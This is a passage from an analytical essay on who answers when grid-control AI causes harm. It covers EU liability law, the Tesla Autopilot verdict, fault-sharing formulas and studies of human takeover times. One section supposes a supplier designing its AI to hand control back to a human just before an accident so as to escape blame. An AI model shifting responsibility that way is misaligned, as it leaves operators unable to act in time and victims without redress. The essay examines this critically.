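Someone whose home ventilator stopped in a blackout cannot examine the grid company's software. The directive leaves the burden of proof with the claimant but lightens it. Once the claim is plausible, a court can order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume a defect if the supplier withholds that evidence, if the product fails to meet safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the product is defective and the damage is typical of the defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage.

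If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult after disclosure, the claimant has to show only that the defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The claimant does not have to explain how the AI works internally. The supplier can rebut all these presumptions, and it has the engineers to do so.

### Why most of the cost of a power cut falls outside the directive

Only individuals can claim, or someone who has taken over an individual's claim, such as an insurer that has already paid. The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. It excludes property used only for work and purely financial losses. If a defective AI caused a power cut, the results would be roughly these:

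| Loss | Claim against the AI supplier under the directive? |
|---|---|
| A patient is injured when a home ventilator stops | Yes |
| Food spoils in a household freezer | Yes |
| A power surge ruins a laptop used for home and work | Yes for the laptop, no for work files |
| A restaurant's stock spoils | No |
| A freelancer working from home loses a day's income | No |
| A factory loses a day's production | No |

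Kristina Hamachi LaCommare and Joseph Eto of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2004 that commercial and industrial customers bore about 98% of the cost of power interruptions in the United States. If Europe's share is similar, the directive excludes nearly all the financial losses from a typical power cut. Businesses would have to rely on contracts or national law, and most have no contract with the AI supplier. Households can claim even small sums because the new directive drops the old €500 threshold, but few people will sue over a freezer of spoiled food unless they can join a collective action.

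For the losses it covers, the directive is stricter than the law on grid companies. Neither a contract nor a national law can cap what a supplier owes an injured person, so Germany's limits on grid companies' payments would not protect the supplier. A mistake by the duty operator does not reduce the victim's claim. The supplier has to pay in full and can then seek a contribution from the grid company if national law allows one.

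These rules also limit how far an EU country could copy nuclear channelling. The directive exempts nuclear accidents that the international treaties cover, but not blackouts, so a national law that sent every claim to the grid company and shielded the AI supplier would probably conflict with the directive.

### The law that would have helped businesses

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had led to the AI's output. Companies as well as individuals could have used it wherever national law allowed them to claim for their losses.

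The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Calls for liability rules have since resumed. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. Meanwhile, a factory that wants to sue an AI supplier over lost production has to prove fault under national rules, most of which predate such systems.

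### What the AI Act asks of suppliers

The AI Act regulates suppliers before anything goes wrong. Once its duties for high-risk systems apply in December 2027, the supplier of infrastructure AI must manage the system's risks throughout its life, use suitable training data, and provide technical documentation and instructions. It must build in logging and the means of human oversight, and achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It must also check the system against these requirements before selling it, which for infrastructure AI it does without an outside body.

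After the sale, the supplier must monitor how the system performs and report serious incidents. If an incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, the supplier must tell the authorities within two days of learning of it.

A breach of these duties can lead a court to presume a defect under the Product Liability Directive. The Directive starts to apply almost a year before the AI Act's high-risk requirements, so claimants cannot base the presumption on a breach of those requirements until December 2027.

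Under Article 25, an operating organisation takes over the supplier's role as provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that that system becomes high-risk. A modification is substantial if the supplier's original assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose.

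Suppose a supplier lets customers choose when AI control starts, from three to ten minutes before an overload. A grid company that changes the setting from five minutes to eight remains a deployer. If it connects an advice-only tool to its circuit breakers, it has probably become the provider. The Product Liability Directive similarly treats anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control as its manufacturer, unless the damage relates to a part they did not affect. Retraining is harder to classify, because a company that retrains an AI on its own network data may make it safer but also become liable for it.

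### Benavides v. Tesla

The most prominent American verdict against the supplier of a driving system involved a driver who was supposed to supervise the car throughout. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot can keep a car in its lane and adjust its speed, but the driver has to watch the road. McGee dropped his phone and reached for it while pressing the accelerator. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked off the road. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

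McGee admitted that he should not have been distracted, and settled separately with Angulo and the Benavides family. Angulo and the family argued that Tesla should have prevented Autopilot from working on that kind of road, used a camera to check that drivers were watching, and made the car brake for hazards outside its lane. They also argued that Tesla's response to inattention was weak. A driver who ignored repeated warnings received a "strikeout" that disabled Autopilot, but only until the driver shifted into park and back into drive. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* records that McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months, including one on the drive that ended in the crash.

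In August 2025 a Miami jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla (Hanson Bridgett, 2025). It set compensation at $129 million, including $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents. Tesla's share was about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, so Tesla owed about $243 million. Tesla had earlier refused to settle for $60 million (Fortune, 2025).

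Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July, Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive award to three times the compensation (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). If the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensation, that limit would be about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

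In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the Chamber and other business groups also argue that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash, that the missing features were not standard in the industry, and that braking for hazards outside the lane would have caused false alarms. The point about false alarms is reasonable, but the one about industry practice is weaker, because General Motors had sold a Cadillac since 2017 whose hands-free system worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to check the driver's attention.

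The verdict does not quite support the view that suppliers answer while their systems are in control. McGee's foot was on the accelerator, and he was responsible for supervising the car. Tesla was liable for how it had designed and marketed a system that shared the driving. Comparable designs in a control room would be an AI that works outside its operating limits, or one that resumes control after an operator has ignored a series of alerts. A grid company can see those alerts and retrain the operator, whereas McGee had no employer monitoring his use of Autopilot.

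Under the new European directive, a manufacturer with a defective product would owe the victims all of their compensation, not 33% of it, because the driver, McGee, was a third party to Benavides Leon's family. The manufacturer would then have to pursue McGee for his share.

Tesla has since settled several similar cases. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), describes a confidential settlement that September over a Model S that hit a parked fire engine in California in 2023, killing the driver. Settlements compensate people sooner, but they keep evidence about the software out of open court and let a supplier pay without publicly explaining anything. This is a drawback for a view that relies on the supplier's knowledge.

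### When "the supplier" is several companies

Tesla made both the car and Autopilot, but a control-room AI might combine one company's model with another's software, and a third company might connect it to the network. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a similar division for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Responsibility can be split among the model's maker, the cloud provider, the company that customised the agent and the user who gave it the task.

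*When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026), published by Just Security in December 2026, finds that essential gaps in liability remain, "especially for AI model developers". These gaps matter more in the United States because the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules to keep AI safe, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). A California law in force since January 2026 stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but it does not determine which of them should pay.

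Herbosch (2025) is less worried, arguing in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* that today's agents resemble ordinary products more than people commonly assume. The EU directive partly supports him, since a victim can claim in full from the maker of the finished product or from the maker of a defective component, and a model can be a component. That works if someone can identify the defective part. But in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026), Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center points out that an agent may divide a task among thousands of other agents, after which nobody can easily reconstruct the chain of decisions.

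The gaps are easier to see in drilling. In *Governance, Accountability, and Regulatory Compliance of AI-Driven Autonomous Drilling Control Systems*, Hnatushenko, Khomenko and colleagues examine AI that steers drills for oil, gas and geothermal wells, sometimes adjusting them every 200 milliseconds. Standard drilling contracts assume that a person is physically in control and have no clauses on autonomous operation. It is unclear whether the AI is a product, for which its maker may be strictly liable, or a service, for which a victim must prove negligence. The EU directive largely settles that point for software, but not for businesses' own losses. It is also unclear whether responsibility passes to a person who overrides the AI too late. The AI cannot see the rock directly, and a well may collapse hours after a bad decision, much as the empty battery in the earlier example caused no trouble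 until the evening.

Hnatushenko and colleagues would divide the duties among three companies. The operating organisation sets safe boundaries, provides an emergency stop and prepares a fallback. The AI's vendor answers for its training data, testing and stability. The integrator, which connects the AI to the rig, answers for the sensors and for making every change of mode unambiguous. If the AI causes harm inside its approved operating limits, a court would presume that the vendor or integrator is liable. If it causes harm outside those limits, the court would presume that the operating organisation is liable, because that organisation should have intervened or never switched the AI on.

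The rule is simple to apply, but it gives the vendor a reason to seek narrow operating limits. The vendor could exclude every network state it had not tested, and cascading failures tend to produce such states. The grid company would then be presumed responsible in the worst accidents, even if the AI had crossed the limit on its own and nobody at the company could have known.

### Who chose the thresholds

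The main objection to holding the supplier responsible is that the operating organisation decides when and how the AI is in control. It sets what triggers AI control, chooses the staffing and may ignore the supplier's advice. Weinstock and two Harvard colleagues compare AI systems to dogs, which are regulated more closely if they are dangerous but still have accountable owners. A dog's owner, rather than its breeder, usually answers for a bite, although Weinstock and colleagues would also let manufacturers be held liable.

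Supporters of the view can reply that the supplier decides which settings the customer may choose. If the software allows a transition period of five seconds when nobody can understand the screen in less than thirty, the supplier has designed in the mistake. This reply fails when the customer deliberately bypassed safe settings that the supplier offered. Product liability law makes roughly this distinction, since it covers foreseeable misuse but does not make a supplier liable for every bad decision its customers make.

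### Handing back control just before the harm

A supplier that is responsible only while its AI is in control could also design the AI to give up control when an accident is near. In 2022 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, analysed 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot had hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before the impact. A system may also shut off because it can no longer cope, so this does not show that Tesla was trying to avoid blame. But a rule based only on who was in control at impact would still have excused Tesla in many of those crashes.

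A rule can keep the supplier answerable after a last-moment handover by covering a period before the harm. NHTSA's crash reporting order covers crashes in which the driving system was on at any time in the previous thirty seconds. A fixed period suits cars better than power grids, where an AI's decision may take hours to cause harm. For a grid, the supplier would have to stay answerable for each action the AI chose until the operator had a realistic chance to reverse it. The timing of the takeover request is also part of the product's design, so a court could treat a badly timed request as itself a defect.

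Keeping the supplier responsible after a handover creates a smaller problem, because the supplier then depends on an operator it does not train or employ. It may make the AI hand over at the first sign of trouble to give the operator more time. But operators who receive twenty needless takeover requests a night will soon stop taking them seriously, so the contract or the regulator would need to limit needless requests as well as late ones.

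### Whether suppliers would leave the market

The business groups supporting Tesla warn that manufacturers will abandon new safety features if one reckless user can lead to such a large verdict. Some carmakers have retreated from Level 3, which shows that companies can drop a feature that is costly and gives them more responsibility. A supplier of grid AI could likewise refuse to offer AI control mode.

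However, $200 million of the $243 million that Tesla owed was punitive damages, and the EU directive provides only for compensation. The directive also lets small software companies agree by contract that a manufacturer using their software will not seek recourse against them. If a supplier sells an AI for advice but will not answer for it when it controls the network, a careful buyer should at least ask why.

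The ability to correct a fault for every customer at once carries a more serious risk, because one bad update can also reach them all. If several grids failed on the same evening, the supplier might go bankrupt before paying most of the claims. Hnatushenko and colleagues propose compulsory insurance for vendors of drilling AI, but report that insurers cannot yet price such risks because legal precedents and standards are lacking. The directive allows countries to set up compensation schemes for victims when the liable company is insolvent, preferably without public money. A scheme funded by all suppliers of control-room AI would resemble the shared second layer of American nuclear insurance.

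Ramakrishnan (2026) argues that when society relies heavily on the developers of the most advanced AI to discover its risks, holding those same developers liable after the event is not enough on its own and is "in certain respects perverse". He proposes that government institutions or neutral experts check the developers' work in advance. The AI Act's self-assessment for infrastructure systems falls short of that.

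### The grid example

In the invented blackout, the supplier has to explain why its AI scheduled the switching action at 18:01:50 and why the AI requested a takeover ten seconds later with the action still pending. If the supplier answers for the actions its AI chose, rather than only for events during AI control, it cannot defend itself by replying that the operator had been in control for twenty seconds when the line tripped.

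Under the new directive, a household with a claim would probably argue that people are entitled to expect an AI not to hand over a network while a dangerous action is still queued. A court could order the supplier to disclose its tests of similar handovers, and could presume a defect if the supplier refused. The operator's failure to cancel the action would not reduce the household's claim. The supplier might still have a defence if it could show either that the action was sound and something else tripped the line, or that the grid company had altered the software to hide pending actions. That alteration might make the grid company the manufacturer of the modified system.

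Suppose the blackout cost €20 million, excluding injuries, and businesses bore 98% of it. Under the directive, individuals could recover at most €400,000 from the supplier, an average of about €2 for each of the 200,000 customers. Whether businesses could recover the other €19.6 million would depend on contracts and national law.

The supplier designed an AI that could hand over control with an action pending, and the grid company put that AI in charge of its lines with a sixty-second transition period. If a court found both at fault, it could make either pay the victims first. To divide the cost between them, it would still have to assign each a percentage of the fault, as the Miami jury did.

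## The view that responsibility should be divided by degree

On this view, responsibility should normally be divided by degree. Each party answers for a share that reflects its contribution, and nobody has to pick a single decision-maker. A court divides responsibility this way when it assigns the supplier and the grid company each a percentage of the fault.

The case for dividing responsibility by degree is strongest in joint control, where the operator and the AI both observe, decide and act. Suppose the AI proposes three ways to relieve an overload, the operator rejects one, the AI revises the other two, and the operator picks one of those. The AI determined the options and the operator chose among them, so holding only the operator or only the supplier responsible would ignore part of how the decision was made.

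An all-or-nothing rule also lets a small difference in the evidence decide the whole outcome. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, point out that civil courts generally treat whatever is more likely than not as certain, so a claimant with a 51% case can recover everything, while one with a 49% case recovers nothing. Dividing damages works better when both parties contributed to the harm than when only one did and nobody knows which, because an equal split in the second case always makes an innocent party pay for half the harm.

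### How courts divide fault

Under *comparative fault*, a court assigns each careless party a percentage of the blame and divides the cost accordingly. The claimant can be one of those parties, so a factory that ignored a warning to test its backup generator might recover only 80% of its losses. Older English and American law often gave such a claimant nothing.

When a party cannot pay its percentage of the damages, the liability rule determines who bears the loss. Under *several liability*, each party owes only its own share, as Tesla did in the Florida case. Under *joint and several liability*, the victim can claim the full amount from any party at fault, and that party can then try to recover the others' shares.

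Suppose a blackout causes €20 million of recoverable losses, and a court finds the AI supplier 60% at fault and the grid company 40%. The supplier then goes bankrupt with only €2 million left for claims.

| Situation | Supplier pays | Grid company pays | Customers receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both can pay, under either rule | €12 million | €8 million | €20 million |
| Supplier bankrupt, several liability | €2 million | €8 million | €10 million |
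| Supplier bankrupt, joint and several liability | €2 million | €18 million | €20 million |

Joint and several liability puts the missing €10 million on the grid company instead of the customers. The customers were not at fault and the company chose the supplier, so there is a case for this rule, even though it seems harsh to make the company pay 90% of the cost for 40% of the fault. The rule also gives the company a reason to check the supplier's insurance before it signs a contract. The percentages still matter, because they determine how the cost is split when everyone can pay.

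### A formula for the operator's share

Judges and juries have no formula for these percentages. Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, industrial engineers at Tel Aviv University, proposed a formula for a related quantity, the person's causal contribution, in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018). They demonstrate it on a weapon that identifies targets while a person decides whether to fire. The same model can describe an operator who acts on an AI's advice.

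ResQu uses *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an event that is certain to happen has an entropy of zero. For a variable X, the formula is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where p(x) is the probability of each possible value and Σ means adding up over all of them. The human share is then

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) ÷ H(Z)

- **Z** is the action that the person and the AI together end up carrying out.
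- **Y₁ … Yₘ** are the measurements the AI takes, such as the current in each line.
- **Yₐ** is the AI's analysis, meaning the probability it gives to each possible state of the network.
- **Yₛ** is the action the AI selects.
- **The vertical bar** means "given". The top of the fraction is therefore the uncertainty about the action that remains once one knows everything the AI measured, concluded and selected.

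The model assumes that information passes through the system without random noise, so any remaining uncertainty must come from the person. The human share ranges from zero, when the AI's variables fully determine the action, to 100%, when they provide no information about it.

ResQu also assumes that the relevant probabilities stay constant and can be learned from a long enough record. It does not account for how long decisions take, which is a serious limitation for handovers. As Douer and Meyer note, the human share of responsibility can be the same for a system that waits for approval and one that proceeds unless somebody stops it. The operator's job is very different under the two systems when there are only twenty seconds to cancel a switching action.

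### A worked case

Suppose an AI recommends raising a power station's output half the time and lowering it the other half. The operator follows the AI's recommendation 90% of the time and overrides each kind of recommendation equally often.

| | Operator raises output | Operator lowers output |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommends raising | 45% | 5% |
| AI recommends lowering | 5% | 45% |

The operator raises output in half of all cases, so without knowing the recommendation, one faces a full bit of uncertainty about what the operator will do. Knowing the recommendation reduces the uncertainty to

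−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bit

The human share is 0.47 ÷ 1, or about 47%. For an AI that only recommends, the 2018 paper also gives the share as [H(X,Y) − H(Y)] ÷ H(X), where X is the operator's action and Y is the AI's recommendation. The four combinations in the table have a joint entropy H(X,Y) of about 1.47 bits, and H(Y) and H(X) are 1 bit each, so the result is again 0.47.

The formula measures how hard the operator's actions are to predict from the AI's advice. Even occasional departures from the advice make the actions much harder to predict, so an operator who departs from it one time in ten has nearly half the responsibility. An operator who departs one time in a hundred has 8%, and one who never departs has none.

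ResQu measures how independent an operator's actions are of the AI's advice, so an operator can raise the score without exercising better judgement. An operator who rolled a ten-sided die and defied the AI whenever the die showed a one would also score about 47%. One who ignored the AI and tossed a coin would score 100%. An operator who always did the opposite of what the AI recommended would score zero, because every action could still be predicted from the advice.

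A low share is ambiguous too. An operator who studies every case and independently reaches the AI's answer 99% of the time gets the same 8% share as one who clicks "accept" without reading. A company could tell the two apart in a simulator by inserting bad recommendations and counting how many the operator catches.

### Students with a decision aid

If the person and the AI value outcomes the same way, ResQu predicts that the human share depends mainly on which of them is more accurate. In Douer and Meyer's calculated examples, the share fell below 20% once the AI was more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from other objects.

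Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested such predictions on 60 students who played factory inspectors. Each item appeared on a screen as a rectangle. Defective items tended to be taller, but the heights overlapped. A red or green light showed whether an automated aid had classified the item as defective. Half the students had an easy version of the task and half a hard one. Each student made 100 decisions with an accurate aid and 100 with a less accurate one.

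| Student's own accuracy | Aid's accuracy | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 69% | 77% |
| Low | High | 12% | 46% |
| High | Low | 87% | 85% |
| High | High | 47% | 60% |

In a second experiment, 30 students did the hard version with two accurate aids. One aid put so much weight on catching defects that about half of its red lights were false alarms. The model predicted that students would rely on this aid much less and have a 73% share of the responsibility, and the measured share was 85%. The other aid weighed errors as the students did. For this aid, the model again predicted a share of 12%, and the measured share was 43%.

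Across the six group averages, predicted and measured shares had a correlation of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The model therefore ranks situations well, but its percentages can be far off. Students with low accuracy and a good, well-matched aid took more than three times the predicted share, apparently because they overestimated their own ability. Their extra involvement made the results worse. In the first experiment, they scored 2.0 on the researchers' accuracy scale with the aid, while the aid alone would have scored 2.3.

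This complicates the view that operators should have a large share as a sign of real human control. Trained grid operators may know their own limits better than students do after a few dozen practice rounds, but more human influence doesn't necessarily mean better decisions.

### Blame in a dairy's control room

Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, applied ResQu to an Israeli cheese factory whose control room manages 30 milk containers. When a sensor reports that a container is empty, the operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a faulty sensor reports that a full container is empty.

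The alerts were right about 99.98% of the time. Flushing a container that still held milk cost an average of 5,040 shekels, while walking over to check cost 750 shekels in lost production. The researchers calculated that an operator should always obey the alert, even when it seemed wrong. An operator who did so would add nothing to the sensor's decision, so their causal share would be zero.

The researchers then described three invented incidents to five people at the factory: a control room operator, a shift supervisor, a production worker, the quality manager and the chief financial officer. Each rated the operator's responsibility from 0 to 100%.

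- **A full container.** The operator obeyed a false alert and ruined 2,000 litres of milk, a loss of 10,000 shekels. The operator who took part in the study gave a low rating, but the supervisor held the operator in the story fully responsible, and the other three gave similar ratings.
- **A partly full container.** The operator obeyed a more plausible false alert and ruined 400 litres, worth 2,000 shekels. The supervisor and both managers now assigned only part of the responsibility. The production worker still assigned all of it.
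- **A needless check.** The operator doubted a correct alert and went to look, which cost 750 shekels. Most of the five approved, and the quality manager joined the operator in giving a low rating, but the other three still held the operator responsible for the delay.

Douer and colleagues rightly call these answers "anecdotal", since there was only one person in each job. They conclude that managers may blame operators who rightly trusted a reliable system. That is plausible, but the managers had a point about the first incident. The supervisor had filled that container half an hour earlier and could have said so if the operator had called. The calculation compared only obeying the alert and walking to the container, so it left out a call that would have taken almost no time. Using the study's own cost figures, even the walk is worthwhile once the chance of a false alert exceeds about 13%.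 The chance could easily be higher than that when a container that normally lasts four hours was full thirty minutes ago.

A later experiment was larger but still used students. Douer and Meyer (2022), in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, put 60 of them in pairs, where one did the inspection task and the other sat behind and watched. The two roles rated the person's overall contribution similarly, but observers gave too little weight to how good the aid was, and the students doing the task tended to attribute bad results more to the aid than to their own limits. The difference was subtler than in the dairy, perhaps because the observers were fellow students who had not lost anything.

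People may also divide blame without any formula. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham ran three studies with 628 participants, who judged invented cases from driving, medicine and the military. In these cases, a human and a machine both acted autonomously. Blame depended on which party had broken a norm rather than on which was human, and the more participants blamed one party, the less they blamed the other. However, a duty operator's position is closer to that of the driver in the study by Beckers and colleagues, who was supervising the automation and drew most of the blame.

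### Counting what would have had to change

ResQu averages over many decisions, so it cannot say who caused one particular blackout. The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern have proposed a measure for single events. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a party's *degree of responsibility* as

1 ÷ (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different before the outcome depended on that party's action alone. If the action was not a cause at all, the degree is zero.

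The main example is an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, any one of the six supporters could have changed the result alone, so k is 0 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other supporters would have to switch before one person's vote became decisive, so k is 5 and each supporter has a degree of 1/6.

In the invented blackout, the result depends on how the control room's software combines decisions:

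| Rule for the fatal switching action | What happened | AI | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either can order it alone | Both ordered it | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both must approve it | Both approved it | 1 | 1 |
| The AI orders it, and the operator can cancel it | The operator did not cancel it | 1 | 1 |
| The AI orders it, and there is no time to cancel | The operator could do nothing | 1 | 0 |

The AI's number describes its part in the event, and we need another rule to decide whether the supplier or the grid company answers for it. The numbers don't have to add up to 1, so a court couldn't use them directly to divide a bill. If a supervisor could also have cancelled the action, the supervisor would have a degree of 1 and nobody else's degree would fall. This seems right for safety checks, since a person who fails to stop an accident should not become less responsible because a colleague failed too.

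The measure does not account for what people knew, so Chockler and Halpern add a *degree of blame*. This is the average degree of responsibility across the situations that a party considered possible before acting, weighted by how likely each seemed. If ten marksmen fire and none of them knows who has the only live bullet, the one who has it causes the death, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

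Suppose the operator could have cancelled the switching action with a single command, but the screen did not show that it was pending. The operator's degree of responsibility is 1, because cancelling would have prevented the blackout. If the operator had no idea that an action might be pending, the degree of blame is zero. A lawyer for the customers would argue that a trained operator should have checked the queue, and Chockler and Halpern allow the calculation to use what someone should have known. The formula does not determine whether the operator should have known, and much of the trial would be about that.

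### A causal share is not a share of fault

A person can contribute a lot to a bad outcome without being to blame. A surgeon contributes more to a death on the operating table than a receptionist does, but may have done everything right. ResQu also produces the opposite error, which is more dangerous in a control room. It assigns a causal share of zero to an operator whose job is to catch the AI's mistakes but who approves everything unread. If liability followed that share, operators could avoid it by not reviewing the AI's decisions.

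Douer and Meyer partly answer this objection in their 2023 paper with separate measures for a single past event. One estimates how much of the information behind a decision came from the person. The other estimates how reasonable the decision was, given what the person knew:

reasonableness = e^U(chosen) ÷ e^U(best)

U is the expected value of an action, *e* is about 2.718, and "best" is the action with the highest expected value. Someone who chooses the best action scores 1.

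In one example, an aid raises an alarm, but the person's own observation strongly suggests there is no problem. The chance of a problem is 72% on the aid's evidence alone, 1% on the person's alone, and 8% on both together. The person ignores the alarm, and there turns out to be a problem. By the first measure, the person supplied 79% of the information behind the decision, and so contributed most to the bad outcome. But the person was not at fault. The decision scores a full 1 for reasonableness because ignoring the alarm had an expected value of 7.6 points, against −8.4 for acting on it.

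This helps, but the reasonableness score changes with the units. If an operator's choice is an expected €1,000 worse than the best one, the score is about 37% when the calculation uses thousands of euros and practically zero when it uses euros. The score can identify the better choice, but a court should not read 37% as a degree of fault.

### Whose probabilities?

All these measures require a model of what happened and how likely the alternatives were. The dairy operators estimated that they had a 90% chance of judging a container's state correctly. A grid company would have to estimate how often operators catch a type of error that may have occurred only twice, and the supplier's expert would give a different estimate. A software update can also make last year's record irrelevant, because ResQu assumes stable behaviour.

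In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) accepts that two similar models can give different answers about whether something was a cause at all, and considers this an advantage because the parties then have to argue openly about which model describes the world better, as lawyers already do. In the blackout, they would have to argue about whether the operator could have cancelled the action in time, since that determines whether the operator's degree is 1 or 0. Douer and Meyer recommend recalculating with different inputs to see how much the answer changes. The uncertainty hardly matters if the operator's share stays between 5% and 10% under every reasonable assumption, but if it ranges from 10% to 70%, the number should not decide anybody's liability.

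### Using the measure before an accident

An operator deciding what to do at 18:02:50 cannot rely on a share of fault that a court calculates three years after a blackout. Comparative fault shares this problem with most liability law, which guides people through duties they know beforehand and divides the costs later. But an operator who expects to bear some percentage of the fault may reasonably wonder which alarms they must handle, and two parties who each expect to pay only part of the cost may each leave a precaution to the other.

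ResQu is more useful at this earlier stage, as Douer and Meyer intended. A grid company could use simulator records to estimate the operator's share in each mode and compare it with the operator's duties. If an operator bears full responsibility for an outcome but has a 3% share in determining it, the post is a moral crumple zone, and the company can find it before anyone gets hurt. The company could then give the operator independent information, more time or a real power to refuse. If none of those would help, it should stop describing the post as a safeguard.

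Such a check would also reveal when a system is only nominally in advice mode. If operators accept 99% of an AI's recommendations, and in simulator tests they also accept most of the deliberately bad ones, the AI is effectively in control. This can happen even when rules require a person somewhere in the process. Douer and Meyer give the example of the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. An organisation may respond by adding an employee who relies almost entirely on the machine's output.

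## Whether a person can take over in time

Under Chockler and Halpern's measure, the operator's responsibility for the invented blackout depends on whether there was time to cancel the switching action. Much of the disagreement about who should answer depends on the same fact. Making one person answerable is fair, and gives that person a useful incentive, only if they can act in time. Passing responsibility back to the operator when a transition period ends assumes that the operator can be ready by then. Holding the company or the supplier responsible depends less on what one person can do, but a company that counts its operator as a safeguard still needs to know whether the operator can intervene in time.

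### The time test

A takeover can succeed only if

time available > time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act

The time a person has to take over starts with the first signal they could notice. It ends at the last moment when starting a remedy would still work, like the grid engineers' "last time to decide".

In the invented case, the AI requests a takeover at 18:02:00 and the line trips at 18:03:10. If a cancel command takes five seconds to reach the equipment, the operator has 65 seconds to send it. The times for the four steps below are also invented.

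| Step | The request displays the pending action | The action appears only in a log |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 5 s | 5 s |
| Understand | 25 s | 90 s |
| Decide | 10 s | 15 s |
| Act | 5 s | 5 s |
| **Time needed** | **45 s** | **115 s** |
| **Time available** | **65 s** | **65 s** |

The operator has 20 seconds to spare with the better display but is 50 seconds short with the worse one. The 60-second transition period does not affect this calculation because the switching action has its own deadline. If the AI had scheduled the action for 18:02:30, the line would have tripped halfway through the transition period.

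Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, do a similar subtraction for cars. Their *takeover buffer* is the time the car allows minus the time the driver takes. They recommend a small positive buffer, because a negative one forces the driver to rush and drivers may dismiss a very early request as a false alarm. The grid operator accepted control after 50 seconds, so the buffer seems to have been ten seconds. But Liang and colleagues measure the time until the driver first deliberately steers or brakes, and clicking "accept" is weaker evidence that a person is ready.

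### How quickly drivers take over

Most measurements of takeovers come from driving. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. On average, drivers braked, steered or pressed a button 2.72 seconds after a takeover request or the appearance of a hazard. Averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across experimental conditions. Holding a device such as a phone added about 1.3 seconds, and drivers were about one second faster when they had taken over once before.

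Drivers also took over more slowly when they had more time, so a slow takeover may only mean that the driver was checking the mirrors. In one experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite, drivers had a 60-second countdown, the same period as in the grid example. They took 19.8 seconds on average to take over, with a standard deviation of 9.3 seconds.

An average doesn't show the slow responses that cause accidents. If individual times in the countdown experiment followed a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses, about one driver in 28 would need more than 40 seconds and one in 300 more than a minute. A control room with one such handover a day would have one that took more than a minute about once a year. Response times vary widely even without an emergency. Claims Journal (2017) describes an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton in which 26 drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7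 seconds to take over on an ordinary stretch of simulated motorway.

These figures show when drivers act, which may be before they understand the situation. In the Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025), 97 people each took eight trips in a driving simulator. The car drove itself for two to four minutes while they did things such as watching a film, playing Tetris or reading a magazine. It then signalled them to take over because of roadworks or because a traffic jam had cleared. Some took longer than the ten seconds that current lane-keeping rules allow. People using phones often took over quickly but kept using them, and participants rarely checked their mirrors. Earlier studies that the Department for Transport cites put response times at 3 to 20 seconds, including the time to become aware of the surroundings.

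A fast takeover can be a bad sign. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, links shorter takeover times to harsher manoeuvres and moderately more crashes. Taking over quickly may contribute to these outcomes, but an imminent crash may also force a driver to react quickly and sharply.

### What carries over to a control room

The general pattern probably applies to control rooms too. People respond more slowly when they are busy with something else, practice helps, a few people take far longer than average, and touching the controls does not prove that a person understands the situation.

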